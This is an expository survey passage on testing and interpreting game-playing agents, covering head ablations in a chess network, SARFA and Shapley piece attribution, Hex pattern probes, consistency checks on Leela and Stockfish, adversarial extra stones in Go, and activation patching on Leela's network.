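Litman makes good use of this figure to rule out another explanation, that the attention layer of block 5 is just where the network settles on its first choice. The check-only move was the first choice in 34% of positions, but the network's preference for it appeared at this layer in about 70%. These percentages are enough to show that in at least 36% of positions, the preference appeared there even though the move was not the network's first choice.

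His other control for the same explanation used the network's second-best move in the original positions. A preference for that move appeared at this layer in only about 18% of cases. This control is less convincing because the second-best move often belongs to a different piece. The low figure could mean that the layer deals with forcing moves, or just that it deals with knights. A second-best move by a knight would have been a better control.

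In Litman's running example, the knight's move is also checkmate. It is still checkmate after the queen is gone, so the move is equally good with or without the fork. He suggests leaving such positions out in future.

Besides deleting the queen, the researcher could stop the knight from attacking it by moving the queen to a square the knight doesn't reach or replacing the queen with a pawn. Moving the queen keeps the material the same but gives the queen new squares to attack and defend. Replacing it keeps the square occupied but still changes the material. If all three edits had about the same effect, the missing attack on the queen would be the likely cause.

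### From fork detector to filter

To find out which part of the attention layer was responsible, Litman ablated its eight heads one at a time in 100 of the fork positions. Ablating head 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and the fork was no longer the first choice in 62 positions. Ablating any other head changed the logit by no more than 0.14 and displaced the fork in at most 11 positions. These results suggested that head 5 detected forks.

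But a knight made the move in all of these positions. The four conditions varied what the knight attacked, so they couldn't distinguish a response to forks from a response to good knight moves.

In the last part of the series, he tested the head on other kinds of position, which he took from real games instead of editing boards, so they aren't minimal pairs. In 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, ablating head 5 changed the fork's logit by only +0.10 on average. If the head detected forks in general, the logit should have fallen sharply. Editing a board to make this comparison would be difficult, because a pawn attacks different squares from a knight, and at least one of the targets would have to move too.

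He then looked at knight moves that attack a piece without really threatening it, for example because it is well defended. When the piece was a queen, ablating the head raised the move's logit by 0.56, so the head had been lowering it and doesn't support every attack on a queen. The rise was 0.13 for rooks, and the change was close to zero or slightly negative for bishops and pawns.

In a second two-factor comparison, he sorted knight moves by whether they were good or bad and whether they made a serious threat. These are the average changes in logit after ablating the head:

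| | No new attack | Serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Good move** | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| **Bad move** | +0.78 | +0.27 |

A negative number means that the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means that the head suppresses it. The head suppresses pointless knight moves, meaning bad moves that threaten nothing, almost three times as strongly as bad moves that threaten something. Litman now describes the head as an auditor of knight moves whose most distinctive job is to filter out the pointless ones.

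This reading also fits the original four conditions. Once the king has moved and the queen has gone, the knight's jump often threatens nothing and has no purpose, so a filter on pointless knight moves should give it little support, and the preference appeared at this layer in only 6% of those positions. Litman could test the filter more directly by ablating the head on the edited boards. If this reading is right, the knight move's logit should fall on the original board and rise on the board with neither threat, at least where the move has become pointless.

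The difference between good and bad moves in the table is harder to interpret, because "good" means that the network ranked the move first, and "bad" that it ranked the move low. The head affects that ranking. If it raised or lowered knight moves in the ranking at random, the ones it raised would still be more likely to come first, and Litman would find that the head supports good moves. Using a separate chess program to decide which moves are good would avoid this circularity.

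### Removing one piece at a time

Litman chose his edits to test a particular idea about forks. Other researchers remove each piece in turn to find out which ones matter for a move. Puri, Verma and colleagues call the method SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* (2019).

In one example, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop there. White's queen has no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so earlier methods marked it as important. They also marked a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move attractive.

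SARFA addresses each of these mistakes with a separate quantity. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of how well it will do after playing $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat a$ be the move it chose. The method converts these estimates into shares with a softmax, $P(s,a)=e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$.

If $s'$ is the state without the piece, then $\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$ is the drop in the move's share. Removing White's queen lowers the estimates for all moves by about the same amount. This change cancels in the fraction, so $\Delta p$ is close to zero.

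For the black pawn, the method leaves out the chosen move and calculates the shares of the remaining moves among themselves. It compares these before and after the removal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The two quantities combine into the piece's score:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

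Suppose the move loses 0.6 of its share when a piece disappears. If the other moves hardly change relative to one another, with $D_{KL}=0.25$, then $K=0.8$ and the piece scores 0.69. If they change a lot, with $D_{KL}=4$, then $K=0.2$ and the score is 0.30.

Puri and colleagues never remove a king, and they skip any other removal that leaves an illegal position. Important pieces can therefore go unscored, such as a pawn that shields its king from check. The calculation also includes only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, so strictly it can't score the piece that makes the move, because removing that piece removes the move too. The published maps highlight that piece anyway, so the program presumably treats it as a special case.

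Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players 15 puzzles to see whether the maps help people. The players solved 57% of them with no map, 72% with a SARFA map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two earlier methods. Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the earlier methods' maps did.

These results show that the maps highlight pieces that matter in the position. They are weaker evidence about how a particular agent chooses its moves. Most of the chess examples use Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead. If removing a knight means the bishop can be captured, any strong program will respond to the change, however it works internally.

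Removing pieces one at a time can also miss how they work together. Suppose two knights protect the same square and one protector is enough. Removing either knight changes nothing, so both score about zero, but removing both loses the game. If an attack instead needs both a rook and a bishop, removing either one ruins it, so each gets full credit. Puri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, along with its inability to show that an empty square matters.

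### Averaging over every combination of pieces

Shapley values deal with this by removing pieces in every possible combination. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In 2025, Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, used them to divide a chess program's evaluation among the pieces on the board. The evaluation $f$ is White's estimated chance of winning. With $n$ pieces besides the kings, the value of piece $i$ is

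$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other pieces. The bracket is how much the evaluation changes when piece $i$ joins the set. The fraction is the chance that exactly the pieces in $S$ are already on the board when piece $i$ arrives, if the pieces arrive in random order.

Both kings always stay on the board. With only the kings left, the game is a draw, so the evaluation is 0.5. The values of all the pieces add up to the difference between 0.5 and the evaluation of the full position.

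Spinnato's first example has two white rooks against a black queen, which the program evaluates as even. He gives the evaluation for all eight combinations of the three pieces, so readers can calculate how much the rook on e4 contributes in each case.

| Other pieces on the board | White's chance without the rook | With the rook | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 98.3% | +48.3 | 1/3 |
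| Other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | +1.7 | 1/6 |
| Queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | +26.0 | 1/6 |
| Other rook and queen | 28.3% | 50.0% | +21.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 28 percentage points. The other rook also gets 28, and the queen gets −56, so the three values add up to zero.

The same rook is worth from 2 to 48 points, depending on the other pieces on the board. If White already has one rook and Black has no queen, White is almost certain to win, so a second rook makes little difference. This is also reflected in $I$. Without Black's queen, the interaction between the two rooks is $99.7-98.3-98.0+50.0=-46.6$ points, because either rook is enough to win.

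White would lose 21.7 points, not 28, if the rook were removed from the actual position. Spinnato warns about this difference, which arises because a Shapley value is an average over many boards, most of them unlike the one being explained. In another of his examples, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because White has a checkmate on several of the reduced boards that lack it. This doesn't imply that White would do better without the pawn in the actual game, though a reader could easily think so.

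Shapley values also hide the distinction that Litman was looking for. If we treat the check and the queen attack as the two "pieces", the four conditions are all the possible combinations, and the Shapley values are

$$\varphi_{\text{check}}=c+\tfrac{I}{2},\qquad \varphi_{\text{queen}}=q+\tfrac{I}{2}.$$

Each threat receives half the interaction. Two threats worth 0.75 each on their own would get the same values as two threats worth nothing on their own and 1.5 together. A researcher needs the four separate results to tell these cases apart.

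Many combinations of pieces produce illegal boards. When the chess program rejects one, Spinnato switches whose turn it is, and if the board is still illegal, he sets the evaluation to 0.5. Both repairs can distort the values. Switching the turn gives one side an extra move, which may decide the game, and 0.5 is a poor estimate for a board on which White is a queen ahead. He doesn't report how often he used either repair.

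The number of combinations doubles with each added piece. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 combinations, which Spinnato considers about the practical limit. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, which give more than a billion combinations, so the program has to sample them when the board is crowded.

### Building positions from scratch in Hex

Researchers can also build a position around the feature they want to test instead of editing an existing one. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible.

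The bridge is the simplest pattern that Hex players learn. It consists of two stones of the same colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player connects the stones by filling the other.

Lovering and colleagues tested an agent of the AlphaZero type, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They built 100 boards for each of nine patterns. For a bridge, they:

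1. placed the bridge at random on an empty board;
2. connected it to the player's two sides, so that the bridge was the only gap left in the chain;
3. connected the opponent's stones up to the bridge, so that the opponent would win by breaking through;
4. added as many random stones as the rules required.

The opponent then plays into the bridge, and the agent has to fill the other cell or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns that help a player connect.

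The researchers forced the reply because the agent's training rewards a slow win as much as a quick one. In one position where it was certain to win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games against itself. It also passed the tests less often when the researchers left out the opponent's connections, which let it ignore the bridge for a while and still win. Failing an unforced test is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't know a pattern.

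Forcing the reply means that the opponent is about to complete a winning chain in every test, so an agent could pass by blocking any such chain without recognising bridges. Lovering and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they note that the agent did better on some patterns than on others, which suggests that the pattern matters. The agent's search might also find the right reply by trying it out. Early in training, the agent with search passed more tests than the network did alone, so a pass by the whole agent doesn't show that the network has learned the pattern.

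They also trained probes to detect the patterns in the network's activations. For each type of pattern, they made comparison boards with the same number of stones by scattering the pattern's stones at random. But they didn't test whether the agent plays badly on boards where the probe fails, and they say their results don't establish a causal link.

The remaining two patterns involve cells that a player should leave alone, such as a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it. At the end of training, the agent still wasted a move on such a cell in 25% of the tests. It may not recognise these cells, or it may recognise them but fill them because the wasted move doesn't hurt its chances of winning. Experimenters could test this by editing the boards so that a single wasted move loses the game, then comparing how often the agent fills the dead cell with how often it fills other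 cells that also lose.

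## Edits that should change nothing, and errors caused by unfamiliar states

An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the correct behaviour. Most of the edits so far change something that should matter to the agent, such as where the goal is or whether a knight attacks the queen. An invariance test in Go, for example, could mirror the board. The rules are the same in either orientation, so a position and its mirror image are equally good for the player to move. If an agent evaluates them differently, we know that at least one of its evaluations is wrong, even without knowing the true value of either position.

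The size of the disagreement also tells us something. Suppose both states have the true value $v$ and the agent evaluates them as $f(s)$ and $f(s')$. Then

$$|f(s)-f(s')|\;\le\;|f(s)-v|+|f(s')-v|,$$

so if the evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. Agreement is less informative, because both evaluations could be wrong by the same amount.

If the test compares moves rather than evaluations, the researcher has to transform the move along with the board. For example, an agent that pushes its leftmost pawn should push its rightmost pawn after a left-right reflection.

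Software testers call the general method metamorphic testing. They use it when nobody can say what a program should output for a single input, but they know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. The method suits chess programs because they are much stronger than anyone who might check their evaluations.

An edit that should change nothing is also a good control edit, because the correct response to it is zero. If the agent responds, something other than the position's value must be the cause. The edit may have produced an off-distribution state, meaning one unlike those the agent was trained on, whether or not the rules allow it. But an equivalent state isn't always less familiar. If a program places pieces at random, the rotated board is as likely to come up as the original, so a difference between the agent's responses to the two shows that it is unreliable on boards of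 this kind, not that the rotation made the board less familiar.

### Leela on equivalent boards

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero with four checks:

- **Board symmetries:** without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and took the largest difference.
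- **Colour mirroring:** if White gets Black's pieces and the reverse, and the other player is to move, the player to move is exactly as well off as before. This works for any position.
- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- **Recommended move:** playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change its evaluation. A small change is normal, because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on.

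Leela searched 400 nodes for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so moving five percentage points of probability from losing to winning adds 0.1. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should match differed by more than each amount listed.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
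|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 synthetic | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 from games | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 from games | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 from games | 0.4% | 0.07% | Below 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but some are extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move allows White to checkmate.

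These rates provide a baseline for judging other state edits. Suppose a researcher moves one knight in an eight-piece endgame and Leela's evaluation changes by 0.06. That single change is poor evidence that the knight's position matters, because rotating or reflecting the board, which should not affect the evaluation, changes it by more than 0.05 in a fifth of such positions.

Search removes much of the inconsistency. When Leela evaluated only one node, the recommended-move check gave differences above 0.1 in 32.9% of positions, compared with 2.6% at 400 nodes and 0.5% at 3,200. Researchers who edit a board and read the network's output without search should therefore expect more noise than the table shows.

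The rates also depend on how researchers choose the positions. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines boards and keeps those with the largest differences. At 1,600 nodes, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions across three runs, compared with 0.05% for random boards.

### Why the symmetry check fails more often

The failure rate above 0.1 was 87 times higher for board symmetries (6.1%) than for colour mirroring (0.07%). The symmetry check used random boards of eight pieces without pawns, and the mirroring check used middlegames from master play. The two checks also differ in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that Leela is unreliable on strange boards.

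The symmetry check takes the largest of seven differences, while mirroring makes a single comparison. This can explain at most a sevenfold difference in failure rates. Even if each failure came from only one of the seven transformations, the average failure rate per transformation would be 0.87%, still about twelve times the rate for mirroring.

The input format probably matters more. Leela's network receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping both the colours and the turn gives it nearly the same numbers as before. The network would therefore probably pass a colour-mirroring test even on very strange boards. A rotation or a left-right reflection does change the input.

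Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish on the same two sets of positions. In the version with a neural network, evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 15.3% of positions under colour mirroring and 5.6% under board symmetries. For the version with handwritten evaluation rules, the rates were 7.9% and 2.5%. Both gaps are in the opposite direction to Leela's, which suggests that synthetic positions alone did not cause the gap in Leela.

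The synthetic positions may still contribute to the largest errors. Above 0.5, the order in the neural version of Stockfish changes back, with 1.8% for board symmetries and 0.9% for mirroring. (Rates for the two programs aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much sooner than Leela does.)

A researcher could separate the effect of the positions from the effect of the transformation by also testing colour mirroring on the synthetic boards and left-right reflection on the game positions. Left-right reflection is valid even with pawns on the board, as long as neither player can still castle.

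### The dispute over Stockfish

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they tried. They used reflections, colour mirroring, recommended moves and the replacement of a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen.

The last of these isn't strictly sound. A queen attacks more squares than a rook, so replacing a rook with a queen can leave the opponent with no legal move while not in check, which is a draw. This replacement also produced the fewest violations.

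They scored positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and allowed for small deviations. Two evaluations $x$ and $y$ count as equal if

$$|x-y|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}\le\delta.$$

The second condition is there because 1,000 and 1,100 both mean an easy win, while 50 and 150 are quite different. With $\delta=0.05$, the first pair passes, since $100/2100\approx0.048$. Unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 100, the second pair fails, since $100/200=0.5$.

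*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study and got almost the same results. Under colour mirroring, 30.93% of positions failed with the strictest tolerances ($\varepsilon=10$, $\delta=0.05$) and 10.48% with the loosest ($\varepsilon=100$, $\delta=0.5$).

However, they doubted that the conditions were realistic. The positions included random boards, endgames and checkmate problems. Stockfish had looked only ten half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, and all four strong players they interviewed considered this search too shallow for any purpose.

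The researchers expected a deeper search to reduce the violations, but on the original positions it didn't. For colour mirroring, the violation rate rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the tolerances. Using only positions from real games, still at depth 10, left the average about the same but cut the rate at the loosest tolerances from about 10% to about 1%.

The violation rates fell sharply only when the tests used both real positions and depth 20. Under those conditions, left-right reflection of 21,000 Lichess positions produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none when the tolerance was above 30 centipawns.

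They also found that the main cause was the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Stockfish skips lines that can't affect the result given what it has already found, so the lines it skips depend on that order, which changes when the board is reflected. When they modified the program to consider corresponding moves in the same order on both boards, 95.4% of the colour-mirroring differences on random boards disappeared at depth 10, as did 64.5% of those on Lichess positions.

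At depth 20, the same modification completely removed only 10% and 5% of the differences, though about half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. Move order therefore explains the shallow results much better than the deep ones. Most of the remaining large differences came from positions where Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but not the other.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the deviations are "a feature, not a bug", because forcing a consistent order would slow the program down without making it play better. That is a reason to leave the program unchanged, but when Stockfish gives two equivalent positions different values, at least one value is still wrong, as Méndez and colleagues assumed.

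After an edit, a program's evaluation can change because of its search rather than any feature of the state. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. In the mirrored position, it gave the corresponding player an advantage of 2.17. At depths 19 and 21, the two evaluations agreed within the medium tolerances. A researcher who tested an edit only at depth 20 could easily mistake a difference of 1.5 pawns for the effect of the edit.

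Two easy precautions are to repeat the test at several depths, and to make the same edit on every equivalent version of the board and compare the results. In Go, each position has eight equivalent versions under rotation and reflection. If an edit lowers a move's log odds by between 1.1 and 1.4 in all eight, the board's orientation has little effect on the result.

Martin and colleagues also report that in each of 200 real positions, the violations stopped beyond some search depth. They ran each search for at most 15 minutes, so they can't exclude violations at greater depths.

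### Extra stones in Go

Rotating a board keeps the relations between all the pieces. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead added one stone, or one of each colour, where they can't affect the outcome. They searched for boards on which a strong program then made an obvious mistake.

The rules don't guarantee that such boards are equivalent, so they needed a judge. They used KataGo, the strongest of the programs they tested, with 800 simulations per move (steps in which the search tries out a line of play). An edited board had to meet these conditions:

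1. Each added stone is worth no more than a pass, which means that it changes the player's winning chance by at most 0.1.
2. It lies inside territory that one player already controls.
3. The same player is to move, and the winning chance stays within 0.1 of the original.

The judge might make errors on the same boards as the program under test. To make this less likely, Lan and colleagues also had the judge evaluate the best move from the original board, and used the higher of the two evaluations.

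A "losing move" had to lower the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The program's original move had to remain good on the edited board, and the new move had to be bad on both boards. In one example, Black can capture a large white group. After the researchers add two pointless stones, KataGo with 50 simulations saves four black stones instead of capturing the group.

One study tested the networks of four Go programs on 99 games, without search. Adding up to two stones could make the networks choose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games, depending on the program. The study then tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

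| Simulations | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong evaluation, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

A little search made KataGo no safer, because the search starts from the moves that the network suggests. At 50 simulations, the success rate fell to 58% (11 of 19 games), but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%.

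Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They could confirm every mistake made by a network alone. Mistakes made by programs that searched tend to be subtler, and the players could confirm only 70% of them.

### A missing feature or an unfamiliar board?

The Go success rates count games in which the search found at least one failure, so a high rate does not mean that a pointless stone usually confuses a strong program. For KataGo's network, the search for a losing move took about 128,000 network evaluations per game, or roughly one success for every 140,000 evaluations. In the search for wrong evaluations, more than 99% of the edited boards failed a quick first check, which required the program's winning chance to differ by at least 0.4 from the judge's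 value for the original board. Some programs were much weaker than others, though, and the search needed only about 40 evaluations to find a wrong one for CGI.

These figures count against the simplest explanation based on unfamiliarity. Strong players rarely play pointless stones inside settled territory, so nearly all the edited boards are unusual in the same way. If that unfamiliarity alone were enough to make KataGo fail, it would have failed on far more of them.

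A missing feature doesn't explain the results well either. The program finds the right move on the original board, so it can respond to the chance to capture the group. It fails only after certain additions.

Lan and colleagues found that the game history is part of the reason. The networks also take the most recent moves as input, and the added stones replace the real last move there. In the example with the large white group, KataGo's network finds the capture, even without search, if White's real last move near the group comes last in the history.

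Depending on the last move is probably useful in ordinary games, where the next move should often be close to it. To reduce this dependence, the researchers averaged the network's move probabilities over two histories with different last moves. The success rate then fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. So the last move accounts for some of the failures, but not most.

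A more direct test would keep the added stones on the board and change only their place in the move history. If the agent makes no mistake when the same stones were played twenty moves earlier, the board position did not cause the original mistake.

### Language models and transformed chessboards

The same kind of test works on agents that read the position as text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models from late 2025 to evaluate chess positions written in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row. Each test used 500 positions or pairs.

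All six language models gave inconsistent evaluations for most pairs when the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees. The share of pairs whose evaluations differed by no more than 300 centipawns (about the value of a knight) ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models did much better when the researchers reflected boards with pawns left to right. GPT-5.1, for instance, was consistent in 73.2% of reflected pairs, compared with 2.8% of rotated pairs.

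The six models often gave no evaluation for the rotated boards. This happened in 1,367 answers, 1,324 of which called the position illegal or impossible. In 818, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

The unrotated boards serve as a control. They were also strange, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. But only 355 answers for these boards, about 12% of the total, lacked an evaluation, compared with 46% after rotation, so the missing pawns can't explain most of the refusals. Rotation also put the white king on one of the two far rows in 444 of the 500 boards, and the king rarely stands there in real games.

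The claims about extra kings suggest that the models misread the text before evaluating the position. Hu and colleagues also described positions from real games in ordinary sentences, and the models' evaluations of the two formats agreed in 54.2% to 97.4% of cases. The researchers didn't describe the rotated boards this way. If the models evaluated rotated boards consistently when given sentences, that would indicate that their errors came from misreading the notation.

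Two details weaken the rotation test slightly. In 223 of the 500 pairs, a player could still castle on the original board but not on the rotated one, so the positions were only roughly equivalent. The researchers kept such pairs only if Stockfish gave both boards similar values. They also asked for each evaluation only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation between answers.

The share of consistent pairs out of all 500 is a fairer measure than the average difference between evaluations, which leaves out pairs where either answer was a forced checkmate. Among the remaining rotated pairs, GPT-5.1's evaluations differed by 2,531 centipawns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 627. But GPT-5.1's average covers 366 pairs and Claude's only 48, largely because Claude often reported a forced checkmate.

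The researchers also gave the models 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings or no black king. An illegal position has no correct evaluation, so the models should have rejected every one, as instructed. The rejection rate ranged from 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat to 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A high rejection rate for illegal positions is meaningful only if the model also accepts legal ones. Grok evaluated 222 of the 500 illegal positions, but refused at least one of the two legal boards in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs. Its refusals therefore don't reliably indicate whether a position is legal.

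### Diagnosing the effect of unfamiliarity

Suppose a researcher adds a white stone that makes a threatened white group safe, and a Go program becomes less likely to attack the group. The program may be responding to the group's safety, or its behavior may have changed only because the new board is unusual. Several checks can help tell these explanations apart, but each has a weakness.

If adding a white stone that saves a group has an effect, the researcher can check whether rarity explains it by instead adding a white stone that is equally unusual but doesn't help the group. The program's move probabilities give a rough measure of rarity, since a stone is rare on a point where the program would hardly ever play. An exact match is difficult because a stone that saves a group is a good move and therefore common, while a useless stone is rare almost by definition. But if the rarer, useless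 stone has little effect, rarity is unlikely to explain the effect of the stone that saves the group. When the edit being tested creates an unusual feature, its controls may be too ordinary to rule out rarity as the explanation.

A large collection of games may contain two positions that differ in little besides the feature being tested. Neither needs editing, because both come from play. The forced-move check uses pairs of this kind, with both positions taken from the same game. For most features, however, close pairs are hard to find after the opening, and the players usually had a reason for the difference. If White left a group unprotected in one game, the rest of the board may have made protecting it unnecessary.

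**Likelihood under a model of the training states.** The researcher trains a second model, $q$, to estimate how probable each state is among those the agent saw in training. The change

$$\Delta=\ln q(s')-\ln q(s)$$

then measures how much less typical the edit made the state. The researcher can choose controls with a similar $\Delta$, or plot the effect of each edit against it. If the edits that barely change the likelihood still have a large effect, unfamiliarity is probably not the cause. But a likelihood sums up the whole board, so one impossible detail among 361 points may lower it very little. The agent may also be sensitive to oddities that the second model overlooks.

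If play continues after the edit and the program returns to its usual standard within a few moves, the error may have had a temporary cause, such as a misleading last move in the history. If the program keeps misjudging the same group, the cause is more likely to be the board position. This check fails when the first mistake decides the game. The results also become harder to interpret with every move, because the edited and original games diverge.

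**Retraining with edited states.** The researcher can train a copy of the program on many boards with useless extra stones until such stones no longer affect its play, then repeat the original test. If adding the protective stone still has its effect, unfamiliarity with extra stones can't be the reason. The training must not include protective stones, because the program could learn the feature being tested from them. As with the fine-tuned version of Leela's network, the result applies only to the copy.

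No single check can show conclusively whether unfamiliarity caused an effect, but the checks fail for different reasons. An effect that remains after comparison with matched controls and also appears in pairs of states from real games is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity.

### When a failure on a legal state counts

One reasonable argument is that errors in unfamiliar states need no special treatment. Every legal state is part of the game, so unfamiliarity explains an agent's mistake but doesn't excuse it. Lan and colleagues take this view and write that a Go program that generalises well enough should find a decent move in any state, as people can. Fluri and colleagues likewise treat every violation of a strict rule as a real error.

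Martin and colleagues object that random boards and shallow searches made Stockfish look much less reliable than it is in practice. They give more weight to the positions and search depths that chess players use.

The two views suit different questions. Any failure counts, however odd the board, if we want to know whether a program is reliable in every legal state. A failure on an odd board is only weak evidence about which features the program uses in ordinary games, because the program may work differently on such boards. Leela's evaluations of some random eight-piece boards are certainly wrong, but they don't show that it ignores the relations between pieces in a normal middlegame.

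A rare failure matters more in practice if someone can cause it. Lan and colleagues could not steer a program into the states they found. For example, reaching a state with a single added stone would require one player to pass when passing is a serious mistake. But an opponent may be able to reach other states that the program handles badly. Hu and colleagues cite research in which programs trained to play against KataGo beat it by leading it into serious blunders. When opponents can do this, they have a reason to create unfamiliar states, so those states are a problem in actual games as well as in experiments.

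## Edited positions as a source for activation patching

A state edit can show that some feature of a position matters to an agent, but it doesn't show where in the network the feature has its effect. Activation patching can help locate that effect. Three studies have used it on Leela's chess network to test whether the network looks ahead, which here means that it works out moves it could play later and uses them to choose its next one.

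### The total effect and its parts

Let $x$ be the clean state, $x'$ the corrupted state, and $L(x)$ the log odds of some move when the network receives $x$. The total effect of the edit is

$$T=L(x)-L(x').$$

A component $c$ might be the activations for one square of the board in one layer. To patch it, the researcher:

1. runs the network on $x'$ and stores the component's activations, $a_c(x')$;
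2. runs the network on $x$ and replaces $a_c(x)$ with the stored values;
3. lets the remaining layers run as normal and reads off the new log odds.

The component's effect is the resulting fall in log odds:

$$E_c=L(x)-L\bigl(x \mid a_c\leftarrow a_c(x')\bigr).$$

Now suppose the researcher replaces an entire layer. Let $h(x)$ be all the activations at the end of that layer, and let $g$ be the rest of the network, so that the output is $f(x)=g(h(x))$. After the replacement, the output is

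$$g(h(x'))=f(x').$$

Patching any whole layer makes the network produce exactly what it produces on the corrupted state, so the effect is always $T$. This assumes that all information about the state passes through the layer. In Leela's network, the list of legal moves does not, because the program applies it after the last layer to give illegal moves a probability of zero. If the edit changes which moves are legal, the researcher has to copy that list too.

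A state edit therefore measures the total effect, and patching smaller components tests which of them transmit it. The components' separate effects may not add up to the total. Suppose the difference between the two runs has reached only two squares, A and B, and the move's log odds are 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run.

| How the later layers use A and B | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both |
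|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Either is enough to support the move | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The move needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If either square is enough, patching one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one would reveal the problem, because restoring A alone would raise the log odds by the full 4. Jenner and colleagues copied from the corrupted run into the clean one. A large effect in their results means that the network's output depended on what was stored at the patched location, but a small effect could mean that the same information was also stored elsewhere.

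### Choosing the puzzles and the edits

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first-move target is g6 and the third-move target is h4.

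They wanted puzzles that simple rules of thumb would not solve. To find them, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 109 million in Leela's. They kept a puzzle only if the weaker network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line of play was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or one in forty. (The two later studies describe the same filter with limits of 5% and 70% for the weaker network.)

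Each puzzle then needed a corrupted partner. A program proposed a few hundred one-piece changes, as described earlier, and discarded any that made the position illegal. The remaining positions had to meet three requirements.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Leela's probability for the old best move falls below 10% | If the move is still good, patching has nothing to disrupt |
| The weaker network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2 | A larger fall often means an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the move's target square |
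| Leela's estimate of the position (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) rises by no more than 0.1 | A larger rise often means that the edit created a better move, for example by leaving the enemy queen open to capture |

A fall of 0.2 in log odds is small, equivalent to lowering a move's probability from 10% to 8.3%. The limit also excludes edits that make the old best move illegal, since the weaker network's probability for that move would then drop to zero.

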